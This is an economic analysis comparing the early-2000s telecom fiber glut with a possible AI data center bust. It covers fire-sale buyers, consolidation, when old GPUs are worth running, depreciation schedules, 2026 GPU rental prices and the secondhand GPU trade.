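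The sale then took another 16 months, mostly because of a national security review. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a panel of government departments that examines foreign takeovers, was concerned about Hutchison's possible ties to the Chinese government. Some US government communications ran over Global Crossing's network. The Defense Department and the FBI reportedly objected most strongly, according to the law firm Wilmer, Cutler & Pickering (2003). Hutchison offered to fill four of the ten board seats with Americans the government had approved. The panel opened a formal investigation anyway, in a letter dated April 28, 2003, and Hutchison withdrew two days later.

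ST Telemedia took over Hutchison's half for another $125 million. The Singapore government indirectly owned ST Telemedia, but the panel had no serious worries about the company. ST Telemedia still had to sign a security agreement with four US agencies, and the Federal Communications Commission made its approval conditional on that agreement, according to the FCC's *Global Crossing Transaction Approved* (2003). Global Crossing also set up a board security committee whose members had military or defense experience, according to CRN's *Global Crossing Emerging From Bankruptcy*.

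The cables lost little value during the 16-month delay, and the company kept serving customers throughout. The same delay would hurt the buyer of an AI cluster much more, because it is about a quarter of the five-and-a-half-year life that Epoch AI assumes for servers. US export controls now also limit who may take AI chips abroad.

### Who ended up owning the networks

At first, ownership spread, and in 2005 the cheap assets seemed to be going to newcomers. The crash had let Indian and Singaporean companies into a business that American and European carriers had dominated, and another buyer, Columbia Ventures, was not a telephone company.

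The newcomers found it hard to make money. Bankruptcy had wiped out the old owners' debts but left the networks in place, so the new owners could charge less than rivals that were still paying interest. TeleGeography's research director told Wired (2004) that he had expected prices to stop falling when they reached cost, but that carriers kept "finding ways of redefining cost." One way to shrink the glut was to buy a rival and shut it down. Young mentions that Level 3, a Colorado carrier that had narrowly avoided bankruptcy, bought the internet carrier Genuity and mothballed it.

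Level 3 survived partly because investors including Warren Buffett put in $500 million in 2002. Over the following decade it bought the most desirable of the leftover US networks, according to a Reuters article in the Lincoln Daily News. The largest was Global Crossing. Lightwave's *Level 3 to acquire Global Crossing* puts the price at $3 billion in shares and assumed debt. In 2014 Level 3 agreed to pay $5.65 billion for tw telecom, whose fiber reached thousands of office buildings. That year analysts expected Level 3 to make its first annual profit in 16 years. The phone company CenturyLink bought it in 2017. Another company, Zayo, bought 25 businesses from 2007 on. One was AboveNet, a fiber company that went bankrupt in 2002 and sold to Zayo for $2.2 billion in 2012.

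Hosting companies went through a similar sequence. They rented out space, power and internet connections for other companies' servers, much as data center landlords do now. Exodus Communications, one of the largest, filed for bankruptcy in September 2001, and the British carrier Cable & Wireless bought most of its business within months. Although Cable & Wireless got the centers cheaply, its American arm went bankrupt in December 2003 because hosting prices were still falling when it took over. Savvis, a smaller American hosting company, bought that arm for $155 million in 2004, and CenturyLink bought Savvis in 2011. Many of the centers kept running through both bankruptcies.

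Ownership of the networks consolidated over about ten years, and the companies that ended up with them were often not the ones that had bought them in the fire sales. Consolidation might be faster after an AI bust, since the hyperscalers already own most of the chips and, unlike most of the telecom buyers, have other businesses that could cover years of losses.

### Who got to use the fiber

Customers got lower prices before the owners had resolved their problems. Dreazen reported that bandwidth prices had fallen by an average of 65 percent in each of the previous two years. By September 2004, prices on long-distance routes had dropped by more than 90 percent in four years, according to Wired. When Columbia Ventures put the 360networks cable back on the market in 2003, its sales director told The Irish Times that he expected to undercut conventional telecom prices by about 80 percent (*Transatlantic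 cable to cut telecom costs*).

Prices depended heavily on the number of sellers. In 2004 a connection between Paris and Frankfurt, which many networks served, cost about a tenth as much as one between Frankfurt and Belgrade, which few did. Prices fell less for local lines to homes and offices, which had less competition. A business line that could serve about 50 employees fell from $1,000–$2,000 a month in 2000 to $650–$700 in 2004.

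Some organizations bought or leased dark fiber. Young reports an average price of $350 to $400 a mile on the secondary market, and as little as $35 on some routes. The University of Minnesota and three other Midwestern universities planned to buy a link to a research hub in Chicago for $2.5 million to $5 million each over five years. The link would let them run engineering experiments that they couldn't run on a rented line. Universities elsewhere built National LambdaRail, a nationwide research network, on dark fiber. Comcast, the cable company, leased fiber from Level 3 to depend less on satellites. In early 2005, Google advertised for someone to negotiate dark fiber contracts.

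These buyers could afford the equipment and the upkeep. Lighting a fiber from New York to Los Angeles would have cost millions of dollars, plus $45,000 to $50,000 a month to maintain and operate it, so most users rented from companies such as Level 3. Direct access spread slowly, even among research institutions. In a government survey cited in *Dark Fiber Is Lighting Up*, in Communications of the ACM, the share of these institutions with a dark fiber connection to their internet provider rose from 29 percent in 2005 to 47 percent in 2011. The share rose from 30 to 54 percent among public institutions and from 26 to 35 percent among private ones. Some of those connections were probably new fiber, so the glut doesn't explain the whole increase.

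Cheap bandwidth helped many people, but it did not make traffic grow much faster than before. Odlyzko had already seen this pattern on the link between the Swiss universities' network and the United States. When the Swiss tripled the link's capacity at the end of 1998, traffic jumped briefly and then returned to its usual growth of about 88 percent a year. One analyst told Laser Focus World that US traffic grew by 85 percent in 2002, after two years of collapsing prices. To use much more bandwidth, people needed faster home connections and new things to do online, and both took years to arrive.

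The history of surplus fiber suggests that cheap GPUs may not find users immediately. AI users may respond to lower prices more quickly, since they can use more computing without waiting for new cables to be laid. A developer can have a model work longer on a problem or run ten copies of an agent instead of one, but the fiber record doesn't show how many would pay to do so.

Consolidation did not bring high prices back, at least on long-distance routes. Fortune noted in 2011, when Level 3 was buying Global Crossing, that dozens of companies could still carry data from Los Angeles to Denver. Different companies often lease strands in the same cable, so many can sell bandwidth even when only a few own cables. If one route was full, customers could send their data through Phoenix. Fiber was widely used even though its ownership was concentrated, but the owners mostly had little use for the spare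 strands themselves, whereas a hyperscaler that trains its own models could use a whole cluster.

Construction was the slowest to recover. Beck, a salesman at the company that ran the old 360networks cable, wrote on a mailing list for network engineers that transatlantic prices could never justify building another system. The last three had cost between $600 million and $980 million, and the market relied on "recycled assets." In the United States, 2011 was the first year since 2000 in which companies laid as much as 19 million miles of fiber. Users got low prices within two or three years of the crash, but builders waited about a decade for demand to catch up.

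### Why old cable stayed useful, and whether chips would

The prices in the table show how far fiber's market value fell, but the fiber was still useful. A buyer who paid two cents on the dollar could do almost as much with a cable as its builder could have.

One reason is that the most expensive part of the work didn't need doing again. Carriers paid $1 million a mile or more to build networks under city streets, according to The Seattle Times' *Fiber-optic lines languish under scarred city streets* (2002). Most of that went on digging and on rights of way, which are permissions to run a cable across someone's land. The glass was cheap by comparison, so carriers put as many as 432 strands in one cable and left empty ducts beside it. Much of the dark fiber therefore added little to the cost of construction. Carriers also waited until a strand had a customer before buying its electronics,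 the part that would have aged fastest.

By contrast, about two-thirds of the money in an AI data center goes to short-lived computing hardware, which builders usually buy before the hall is ready or as soon as it is. The accelerators correspond to the electronics at the ends of a fiber cable, and the closest match for dark fiber is an empty hall with a working grid connection. At most a third of the money in a finished center goes to parts that would still be useful after a ten-year wait like the one after the telecom crash.

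Unused fiber on land was also cheap to keep. It uses no electricity and carries light about as well after ten years as after one. Undersea cables cost more to keep. TeleGeography's analyst warned that VSNL might not make a profit even on a network it had bought for "cents in the dollar," because all such networks are expensive to maintain. A chip that is switched off also costs little to store, but it falls further behind newer chips every year. Once chips are running, spending on electricity can soon exceed a discounted purchase price. Someone who bought a $44 billion, one-gigawatt center at the 360networks discount would pay about $1 billion, then spend that much again on electricity in less than two years, at Epoch AI's estimate of $590 million a year.

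The most important difference is in how the equipment improves. A carrier could multiply the capacity of an old cable by changing only the electronics at its ends. Early systems sent one stream of light down each strand, but by 2004 carriers could send 96 or more, each carrying 10 billion bits per second. FLAG's cable from Britain to Japan opened in 1997 with a capacity of 10 billion bits per second, and engineers were raising it to as much as 80 billion when Reliance bought the company, according to DQIndia's *A Jolly Good Bargain*. Upgrades could raise the 360networks cable to more than ten times its original capacity. Its owner later tested channels of 100 billion bits per second on it, according to Converge Digest's *Emerald Networks Plans $300 Million TransAtlantic Cable*.

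Each improvement helped the owners but also added to the glut. The improvements did not keep every cable in service. In 2002 the operators retired TAT-8, the first transatlantic fiber cable, after 14 years. One channel on a new cable carried about 18 times as much as all of TAT-8.

Nobody can upgrade an accelerator in this way. Better software can get more work out of it, but much of that software will also run on newer chips. An accelerator's owner is more like the customers who bought a fixed amount of capacity on an undersea cable under a 25-year contract. Odlyzko pointed out that if a customer's traffic doubled every year, it would need almost ten times as much capacity within three years, and keeping the old link alongside the new one would not be worth the trouble. He thought buyers should write off such contracts over about three years. The world's AI computing capacity has been growing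 even faster, 2.6-fold a year, or almost 18-fold in three years. A bust would slow that growth, so old chips would stay useful for longer.

A building is more like a cable, because a new owner can replace the old racks with better ones. It can supply only so much power and remove only so much heat, however, so newer racks may need different cooling. The grid connection is most like a trench. It takes a long time to get, it doesn't become obsolete, and each generation of more efficient chips does more computing with the same power. The TIA estimated that a new long-distance fiber link could take two years if the carrier needed permits and digging, which gave the owners of existing routes an advantage even in a glut. A site that already has power would have the same advantage once construction resumed.

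Much of the surplus fiber was in the wrong place. Carriers had built many parallel routes between the same large cities, then run out of money before reaching customers' buildings. Much of the long-distance fiber stayed dark for over a decade, while local lines became the fastest-growing part of the business. A power connection at a remote site could likewise go unused for years if the next builders wanted to be somewhere else. Unlike cables and buildings, chips can be moved by truck, but whether the move is worth the money depends on how long they can still earn more than they cost to run.

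## How long an old accelerator is worth running

An accelerator is worth running as long as it rents for more than its owner would save by shutting it down, whatever the owner paid for it. Nvidia's H100 still rented for well above that in late 2026, so a cluster of them could keep running even if a bust ruined its owner.

### When to switch a chip off

An H100 draws up to 700 watts, or about 1.4 kilowatts with its share of the server and the cooling. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, close to the price in Epoch AI's cost model, its electricity costs about 11 cents an hour.

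The cost of space depends on who owns the building. A company that owns both the chips and the hall saves almost nothing on space by switching the chips off, while a neocloud in a rented hall saves the rent if it can get out of the lease. Based on Epoch AI's figures, a building with its power and cooling costs $14 billion per gigawatt. At a yearly charge of 13 percent, the landlord needs about $1.8 billion a year per gigawatt, or 21 cents an hour for each kilowatt of server power. An H100's share is around 26 cents an hour. After a bust, a landlord with several empty halls might accept less.

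The cost of repairs and staff is harder to estimate. About 9 percent of GPUs fail in a year, according to the data scientist David Bader, quoted in Duffy's CNN article *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout*. If an owner replaced each failed chip with a used one for $5,000, repairs would cost about 5 cents an hour per chip. Another 5 cents for staff would give a site with 100,000 GPUs about $44 million a year, enough to employ roughly 200 people. The $5,000 price and the staffing level are assumptions, but doubling both would add only 10 cents an hour per chip.

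| Avoidable cost per H100-hour | Own building | Rented hall |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 11 cents | 11 cents |
| Space | about 0 | 26 cents |
| Repairs | 5 cents | 5 cents |
| Staff | 5 cents | 5 cents |
| Total | 21 cents | 47 cents |

In mid-October 2026, the H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in an index of actual neocloud deals, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). If customers rented the chip around the clock, that price could fall by 83 percent before an owner leasing data center space switched it off, and by 92 percent before an owner with its own building did.

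Few chips would be rented around the clock in a glut. A chip rented only half the time would need about twice the rent while it worked, so the thresholds would rise to roughly 94 and 42 cents, or slightly less because an idle chip uses less power. Owners with expensive electricity or bad leases would switch off their chips first, and the reduced supply would help hold up rents for the others.

The same rule explains why bitcoin mining machines have had short lives. David Rosenthal's blog post *Depreciation* (2025) criticizes an analysis that counted a mining machine as obsolete only once newer machines had crowded it out completely, after about four years. Rosenthal argues that a machine is obsolete as soon as the bitcoin it earns no longer pays for its electricity. An estimate on that basis gave a life of five quarters. He expects the value of old AI chips to drop just as suddenly once they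 earn less than the cost of their power.

Bitcoin mining machines are a useful comparison, but old accelerators will probably stay worth running for longer. Miners compete for a fixed number of new coins, so every better machine takes income directly from the older ones. Demand for AI can grow, so a new accelerator doesn't necessarily take work from an old one.

### Wearing out and falling behind

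If 9 percent of working GPUs failed each year, the rate Bader gives, and nobody repaired any, 75 percent would still work after three years and 62 percent after five. That is hard to reconcile with Doctorow's claim that AI companies' GPUs burn out in two or three years. Bader puts the failure rate for CPUs, the ordinary processors in other servers, at around 5 percent. The CNN article doesn't cite a study for either rate or say how heavily the machines were used. Failures could also become more common with age, so the five-year figure is less certain than the three-year one.

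But a cluster needs constant maintenance. At that failure rate, more than half of eight-GPU servers would lose at least one chip within a year, and a 72-GPU rack would lose six or seven. If a bankrupt owner dismissed its technicians, many servers could stop working properly even though most of their chips were still good. A buyer could repair some servers with parts from others, and in a glut those parts would be cheap.

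A chip usually becomes too outdated for its most lucrative work long before it breaks. Duffy reports that experts estimate a chip can train large language models for 18 months to three years, then do less demanding work for several more years. Bader estimates 18 to 24 months for training and about five more years for inference. Tim DeStefano of Georgetown University expects chips to break down after five to ten years but to be economical for only three to five.

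Nvidia responds that software updates keep old chips useful. Its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said in late 2025 that GPUs the company had shipped six years earlier were still running at full utilization. This shows that some chips can still be useful at that age, but not how many of the original chips had failed or how much revenue the rest generated.

### When power is short

A stricter rule applies to a data center that has no electricity to spare. Every kilowatt that an old chip uses is a kilowatt that a newer one could use, so the old chip may have to go while it is still making money. Kshirsagar made this argument in his December 2025 note for Princeton CITP. The owner should replace an old chip when

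(R_new − K) / P_new > R_old / P_old

where R is the rent per hour, P is the power each chip needs in kilowatts, and K is the new chip's purchase price, spread over its life as an hourly cost. Electricity drops out because a kilowatt-hour costs the same whichever chip uses it. The formula also ignores staff and repairs, which are small, and whatever the owner could get for the old chip.

Prices from late 2026 give a rough idea of how this works out. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, equates a 50-megawatt cluster with about 24,000 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs in *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), or 2.1 kilowatts each. The closely related B200 cost around $50,000 at launch, which comes to $1.37 an hour at Epoch AI's yearly charge of 24 percent for servers. EconoTimes reported that the B300, the GPU in GB300 racks, rented for $10.85 an hour in late November. The H200, an H100 with more memory that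 needs about the same power, rented for $6.53 an hour, according to Parekh.

| Earnings per kilowatt, per hour | At late-2026 rents | If all rents halved | If all rents fell 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 already installed | $1.96 | $0.98 | $0.39 |
| H200 already installed | $4.66 | $2.33 | $0.93 |
| New B300, after purchase cost | $4.55 | $1.95 | $0.38 |

An owner short of power had a strong reason to replace H100s with B300s and almost no reason to replace H200s. Before subtracting its purchase cost, the B300 earned about 2.7 times as much per kilowatt as the H100 but only 12 percent more than the H200. The rents come from different indexes and slightly different dates, so small gaps mean little. Kshirsagar cited an index that rated Blackwell, Nvidia's B200 and B300 generation, as roughly 25 times more efficient than its predecessors, but renters paid far less than 25 times as much per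 kilowatt.

The other columns show why a bust might lengthen an old chip's life. The calculation keeps the price of a new chip the same while rents on all chips fall, so buying a new one becomes less attractive. If rents halved, H200s would be worth keeping even where power was short, and if rents fell 80 percent, replacing an H100 would hardly be worthwhile. Lenders who had just lost money would probably also want a higher return. At 20 percent instead of the usual 8 to 10, the new chip would cost about $1.80 an hour.

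A bust would also leave some sites with more power than their chips could use. Their owners could keep running the old chips and still add new ones later, so the old chips would only have to earn more than their avoidable cost. And if most companies stopped buying chips, fewer new ones would arrive to push rental prices down.

New chips might also get cheaper, which would make replacing old ones more attractive. If new chip prices fell as far as rents, owners short of power would have as much reason to replace H100s as they had before the bust. Sellers with unsold servers might well cut prices that far. However, many of the nearly new chips in a fire sale would already be running at sites with their own power, and moving them would make sense only if they could earn more elsewhere.

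A bust therefore lengthens a chip's working life if rents stay above the costs its owner would save by shutting it down, and if new chips remain expensive or hard to finance. The chip would still earn less in each of those extra years.

### The accounting life

A company usually subtracts the price of a server or chip from its profits gradually, over an accounting life that it has some freedom to choose. A $50,000 chip reduces profits by $10,000 a year over five years but by almost $17,000 a year over three.

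The large cloud companies have mostly chosen longer lives. Rosenthal quotes The Economist as reporting that Microsoft went from four years to six in 2022, Alphabet did the same in 2023, and Amazon and Oracle went from five to six in 2024. Meta moved from five to five and a half in January 2025. Amazon then returned to five years for some equipment, and said this would cut its 2025 operating profit by $700 million, or about 1 percent.

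Critics think five or six years is far too long for AI chips. They often quote Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said in March 2025 that once Blackwell was shipping in volume, "you couldn't give Hoppers away." (Hopper is the generation that includes the H100 and H200.) The short-seller Jim Chanos argued that if Meta's chips really last only two or three years, most of its profits are overstated. The Economist calculated that writing servers off over three years would cut the combined market value of five large technology companies by $780 billion, and that doing so over two years would cut it by $1.6 trillion. Both figures assume investors would keep paying the same multiple of profits.

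The dispute also matters to lenders. Rosenthal imagines a borrower that defaults a year after receiving its chips. A lender assuming a five-year life would value the chips at 80 percent of the purchase price, but he thinks a buyer who knew the next generation was six months away might value them at only 20 percent.

Much of this argument confuses whether a chip is worth running for six years with whether it was a good purchase. Suppose a $50,000 chip in its sixth year earns 13 cents an hour more than its avoidable cost. Its owner is right to keep it on, but that margin comes to about $1,100 for the year, against a depreciation charge of more than $8,000 on a six-year schedule. Kress's six-year-old GPUs are evidence for a long working life, but they would support the six-year depreciation schedule only if their rents had also stayed high.

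Rents have changed too much for anyone to know in advance how long an accelerator will be worth running. In 2025 the lowest rent for a B200 was $2.80 an hour, as Rosenthal notes, so the chip needed about two years of continuous rental for its income to match its purchase price. At the $9.52 an hour that EconoTimes recorded in late November 2026, that would take a little over seven months.

### Rents from 2023 to autumn 2026

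H100 rents fell steeply from the peak of the 2023–2024 shortage, then recovered for most of 2026.

| Date | H100 rent per hour | Kind of price |
|---|---|---|
| Peak of the shortage | over $8 | market rate |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | one-year contract |
| December 17, 2025 | $2.10 | rental index |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | one-year contract |
| Mid-October 2026 | $2.74 | actual neocloud deals |
| Mid-October 2026 | $3.53 | median advertised rate |

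The one-year contract prices come from SemiAnalysis and the two October 2026 figures from EconoTimes. The peak and the December price, which the data company Silicon Data measured, are in the Princeton CITP note. Only the two one-year figures are directly comparable, because the prices are for different kinds of rental. Those two rose by almost 40 percent in five months. Rents fell by nearly 80 percent from the peak to the lowest price. Another fall of that size from $2.74 would cut the H100's rent to about 58 cents, still just above the avoidable cost of a fully rented chip in a rented hall.

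H100 rents recovered, although most people in the industry had expected them to keep falling as Blackwell arrived. SemiAnalysis attributes the recovery mainly to demand from AI agents, video and image generators, and open-source models. Supply also tightened as server memory became four to five times as expensive within a year, server makers raised prices by more than the added memory cost justified, and some operators delayed or abandoned new clusters. By early 2026, half the providers SemiAnalysis asked did not have even a 64-GPU cluster of H100s or H200s available to rent. Some customers were renewing H100 contracts at the rates they had agreed to two or three years earlier.

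The even older A100, which Nvidia introduced in 2020, recovered too. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, a September 2026 paper from the GPU rental platform Ornn, reports that customers were renting 90 percent of the A100s on offer at the start of that month, up from 74 percent in March. Short-term rents rose 20 percent over the same period, even though providers offered 13 percent more of the chips.

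An old chip can sometimes do a job more cheaply than a new one because its rent is so low. Ornn calculated the cost of renting GPUs to run gpt-oss-120b, a model that uses only a small part of its network for each word. With the chips fully busy, a million output tokens (pieces of words) cost 12 cents on an A100, 15 on a B200 and 27 on an H100. For a model that uses its whole network for each word, the B200 was by far the cheapest. The A100 and H100 tests used different software setups, so the paper's ranking of those two is uncertain. Still, the results suggest that old chips could be used after a bust for jobs that aren't urgent, such as processing large batches of documents.

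### Kshirsagar's three tests

Nvidia defends long chip lives on the grounds that a chip can start out in training, move to inference, and later be used for general scientific computing. Kshirsagar replied that three conditions would have to hold before this secondary market could justify a five- or six-year accounting life. Those conditions can now be checked against a year of prices.

Old chips would need enough buyers. Kshirsagar pointed out that Nvidia's data center business was selling more than $115 billion of equipment a year, while the usual buyers of older chips made up a market only a fraction of that size. In 2026, demand for old chips was much stronger than he expected, but according to SemiAnalysis, much of it came from leading AI developers renewing contracts for their H100 and H200 clusters. A bust would hit these same customers. Anthropic has already declined to renew its rental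 of about 50,000 H200s from SpaceX.

New chips would also have to arrive slowly enough for buyers to absorb the old ones. Kshirsagar compared chips to Teslas. When Tesla cut the price of its new cars, used ones lost 25 to 30 percent of their value a year, because people had less reason to buy used. Nvidia releases a better GPU every 12 to 18 months, which has a similar effect on older ones even if it never cuts a price. Buyers still absorbed the old chips in early 2026, partly because of the memory shortage and delayed construction. That will get harder as shipments grow. Parekh quotes a JPMorgan estimate that shipments of AI chips will rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027.

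Finally, rents would have to reflect strong demand for used chips, and Kshirsagar said they didn't. In December 2025 the H100 rented for $2.10 and the A100 for $1.35, and he concluded that both rents had collapsed to "their OpEx + a small margin," or little more than operating cost. If he meant the cost of keeping the chips on, he was wrong, because the H100's rent was four to ten times its avoidable cost, depending on who owned the building. He would be closer to right if he included loan payments, but the owner still owes those after switching a chip off.

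Kshirsagar also thought the A100's rent was suspiciously close to the H100's, since the A100 had cost a third as much. Ornn's figures suggest a less alarming explanation, that the older chip is nearly as good for some jobs. Kshirsagar's prediction that H100s would become uneconomic at any rent in power-constrained data centers had not come true by late 2026 either. But his tests were for a market with too many chips, and for most of that year there were too few.

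### The slide of November 2026

Rents began to fall in the autumn. Parekh reports that Ornn's index of actual rentals shows the B300 down 24 percent from mid-October to late November. The H200 fell 16 percent and the B200 about 9 percent from their peaks in early November. The Information found that rental prices in multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced server chips fell 30 to 40 percent within a few weeks, according to *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news agency Cailianshe.

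The report gives two main causes. First, a new US export rule left extra chips on the American market, at least for a while. Parekh explains that the rule stops Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips in Southeast Asian data centers, so some of those chips are likely to go to the United States instead. Second, higher borrowing costs and delays in building data centers reduced AI companies' demand for chips.

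Contract length probably explains much of the difference between 9 percent and 40 percent. A three-year price is roughly the average of the rents that both sides expect over that period. If they expect rents of $10 an hour in the first year, $8 in the second and $6 in the third, they will settle on about $8. Suppose they then learn that many more chips are coming, and now expect $9.10, $5 and $2.50. The first year's rent has fallen by only 9 percent, but the contract price has fallen by 31 percent, to about $5.50.

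People in the market already expected rents to decline. In August, Ornn's analysts estimated the price of a five-year B200 contract at 54 percent of the one-month price, which implies that they expected the last two years to rent for about 31 percent of that price. These were estimates, not offers. In April, by contrast, some companies had been so anxious to secure computing capacity that they paid more for long contracts than for immediate rentals, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Some of the autumn fall may have been the end of that premium.

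Short-term prices can also lag changes in demand. SemiAnalysis explains that providers usually set a fixed rate for on-demand rentals and leave it alone for months, so when demand weakens, machines go unrented before the posted price falls.

Rents for small and large clusters have also moved in different directions. SpaceX cut its rents for small Blackwell clusters to about what its largest customers already paid. Elon Musk, its chief executive, then said that groups of roughly 5,000 GPUs or fewer were getting cheaper while tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive, some of them by a lot. EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) adds that he said the company's average rent per GPU was still rising. Musk has an interest in saying so, but the pattern makes sense because far fewer sellers can offer a large training cluster than a few servers.

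Reported prices also depend on who is reporting them. Eugene Cheah, who runs the AI company Featherless AI, said he had leased B200s and B300s for three to five years at 20 percent below October's average rent, according to Cailianshe. His figure comes from an actual lease, but it covers only one buyer. Advertised prices can be far from actual ones. For the H100 in October, the median advertised rate was 29 percent higher than the actual rate. The mix of sellers can also distort an average. In 2025 the hyperscalers hardly changed their prices, while newer and smaller competitors kept undercutting them.

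Some indexes would also miss a sudden fall because of how they are calculated. SemiAnalysis's *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes a limit that rejects implausibly large jumps in price. This keeps out errors but could delay the appearance of a genuine crash in the index. The index includes surveys of contract prices only for the H100, so a drop in the price of multi-year Blackwell contracts wouldn't directly affect it.

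Rents could fall further even if people keep using more AI. Phillips (2026) reports in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that the prices AI companies charge per token plunged in 2026 as GPU rents rose. Usage surged, but customers' spending slowed sharply. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, told Phillips that the businesses using AI most were slowing their spending fastest because cheap models could do much of the work. An AI developer that earns less per token can't pay rising rents for long unless its chips produce many more tokens per hour or investors cover the difference.

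The market fell unevenly even in the last week of November, when rents for both Hopper chips and the B200 rose, according to EconoTimes. All these rents remained far above the cost of keeping an H100 running, so the danger at these prices is to owners with debts.

Lenders would have trouble working out what those owners' clusters could earn. SemiAnalysis, which sells its own rent index, says in *How to Price a GPU Loan* that very few other well-constructed ones exist. On December 1 the financial data company S&P Global launched daily price assessments for the H100, H200, B200 and B300, as the Taiwanese site Yam News reported in *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標* (2026). The assessments cover on-demand rentals and cheaper ones that the provider can interrupt, but not the multi-year contracts whose prices had reportedly fallen most.

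## Earlier GPU gluts and today's secondhand trade

An owner that can't rent out its chips can try to sell them. Used GPUs have flooded the market twice before, in 2018 and 2022, both times because cryptocurrency mining had become unprofitable. Those were mostly gaming cards, which anyone with a home computer could use, so they were much easier to sell than the chips in an AI data center.

### The mining busts of 2018 and 2022

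Miners of Ethereum, a cryptocurrency, earned new coins by running calculations on GPUs. In 2018 the price of a coin fell from about $1,400 to less than $100. Miners stopped buying GPUs, and many sold the ones they had. Nvidia took months to clear its unsold gaming GPUs.

The neocloud CoreWeave started in 2017 as a mining company, Atlantic Crypto, and moved into renting out GPUs after that bust. Its founders brought their experience of running GPUs, but they built the AI business on new chips bought with borrowed money rather than on old mining cards. In 2023 CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion against a fleet of H100s, according to Barkr's *GPU Resale vs Rental* (2026), a market report from a company that values collateral for lenders.

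The second bust was easier to predict. Ethereum's developers had long planned to replace mining with a system that needs very little computing, and after several delays they made this switch, called the Merge, in September 2022. Until then, roughly 20 million GPUs had been mining, according to *GPU Prices leading up to the Ethereum Merge* (2022). A day after the Merge, GPU mining was no longer profitable, Tom's Hardware reported in *GPU Mining No Longer Profitable After Ethereum Merge*.

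Most of the fall in card prices came before the Merge, while the cards could still mine. Hashrate Index found that three popular gaming cards, the RTX 3070, 3080 and 3090, lost about 60 percent of their price between August 2021 and August 2022. The RTX 3080 cost more than $1,000 early in 2022. By midyear it sold for less than $650 on eBay, and some sellers offered lots of six at about $417 a card, according to 3DTested's *Below MSRP and Only Getting Cheaper*. An RTX 3080 then earned about 85 cents a day from mining after electricity, so even at $417 it would have needed 16 months to pay for itself, and the Merge was only months away.

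Gamers were the expected buyers. Miners had bought an estimated 35 percent of consumer graphics cards during the boom, according to TechSpot's *Used graphics card prices fall up to 50%*, so many gamers had gone without. PC Gamer's *Miners are dumping GPUs via livestreamed auctions* reported that some miners sold in bulk by livestream, and that one such auction brought $300 to $350 for each RTX 3060 Ti. Liu, in *Crypto Miners Start Dumping GPUs, RTX 3080s Listed for $523*, advised against buying cards that had run around the clock, even at an attractive price.

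Gamers could also use cryptocurrency miners' cards, but an H100 has no video output and is useless for gaming. In an AI bust, its buyers would have to come from a much smaller group who still wanted to run AI models or scientific calculations.

### How data center GPUs change hands

Dealers already run a professional trade in used data center GPUs. *Used GPUs for AI*, by Philpot, the marketing director of the cryptocurrency mining and computing company Luxor Technology, describes how it works. Most of the supply comes from hyperscalers replacing older machines, and some from companies that have ended AI projects. Specialist firms buy the retired equipment, erase the data, test the parts and resell them. The main buyers are neoclouds, which can launch more cheaply with used servers, but smaller companies and research institutions buy them too.

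Philpot reports that refurbished H100s, which a dealer has tested and certified, sell for 15 to 25 percentage points more than untested ones. Some used servers need new memory or storage, and both have become expensive.

Warranties often end with the first buyer. IntuitionLabs' *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* (2026) compared dealers' terms. ServerMonkey covers most servers for a year, while Alta Technologies covers most listings for 90 days and offers some customers three years. ServerMonkey's warranty and Alta's three-year warranty don't transfer to the next owner. Nvidia publishes no standard warranty period for its data center GPUs. A creditor selling a failed company's servers might have no guarantee to offer, which matters because about 9 percent of GPUs fail in a year. The creditor could pay a dealer to test the servers first, if the dealer had room for thousands of them.

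Some of the chips in this trade have never been used. According to Barkr, Blackwell GPUs began to reach the secondhand market in quantity in early 2026, mainly from canceled orders and short leases. More arrived in November. Within days of the new US export rule taking effect, sellers were offering thousands of B300s meant for data centers that rent to Chinese customers, according to *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026).

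### What used chips cost in 2026

Nobody publishes a reliable record of completed sales. IntuitionLabs tried to collect eBay's sold prices, but the site blocked its requests, so it relied on forum posts and dealers' own figures. SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026) reports that Compute Exchange opened a marketplace for those used chips in July. The company publishes price ranges based on suppliers' quotes and brokers' data. Philpot warns that private deals can close well below advertised prices.

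| What is for sale | Price per GPU | Kind of price |
|---|---|---|
| Eight A100s on a bare server board | about $1,800 | eBay listing |
| Loose A100 module, 40 GB | $2,500 | forum comment |
| A100 card, 40 GB | $4,500 | private seller's asking price, 2025 |
| Refurbished A100, 40 GB | $7,800 | dealer's listing |
| Used A100, 80 GB | $7,000–9,500 | Compute Exchange's estimate |
| Used server with eight H100s | $19,000–22,500 | Philpot's estimate |
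| Used H100 module | $22,000–27,000 | Compute Exchange's estimate |
| Single H100 | $25,000–30,000 | Barkr's estimate |

In these figures, H100s cost less per GPU in whole servers than as single cards, even though they should cost more because the price includes the rest of the server. Buyers also prefer whole servers, which sell about four times as fast as single cards in Barkr's data. Most likely, sellers of single cards are asking for more than most of them get.

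Barkr's main finding is that resale prices are steadier than rents. Its index of used GPU prices reached a record in March 2026, 18 percent above its July 2024 level, even though H100 rents were 60 to 70 percent below their 2024 peak. Barkr concludes that lenders shouldn't judge their collateral by rents. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells resale valuations to lenders. It also collected the prices during a shortage, and the same report says that no modern GPU data center was known to have closed for lack of tenants.

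The mining busts suggest that resale prices can be slow to follow income. After China banned cryptocurrency mining in 2021, the income from a given amount of Ethereum mining power fell 47 percent in one month, according to Hashrate Index. Resale prices for the RTX 3070 and 3080 fell only about 25 percent over two months, but a year later they were down 60 percent.

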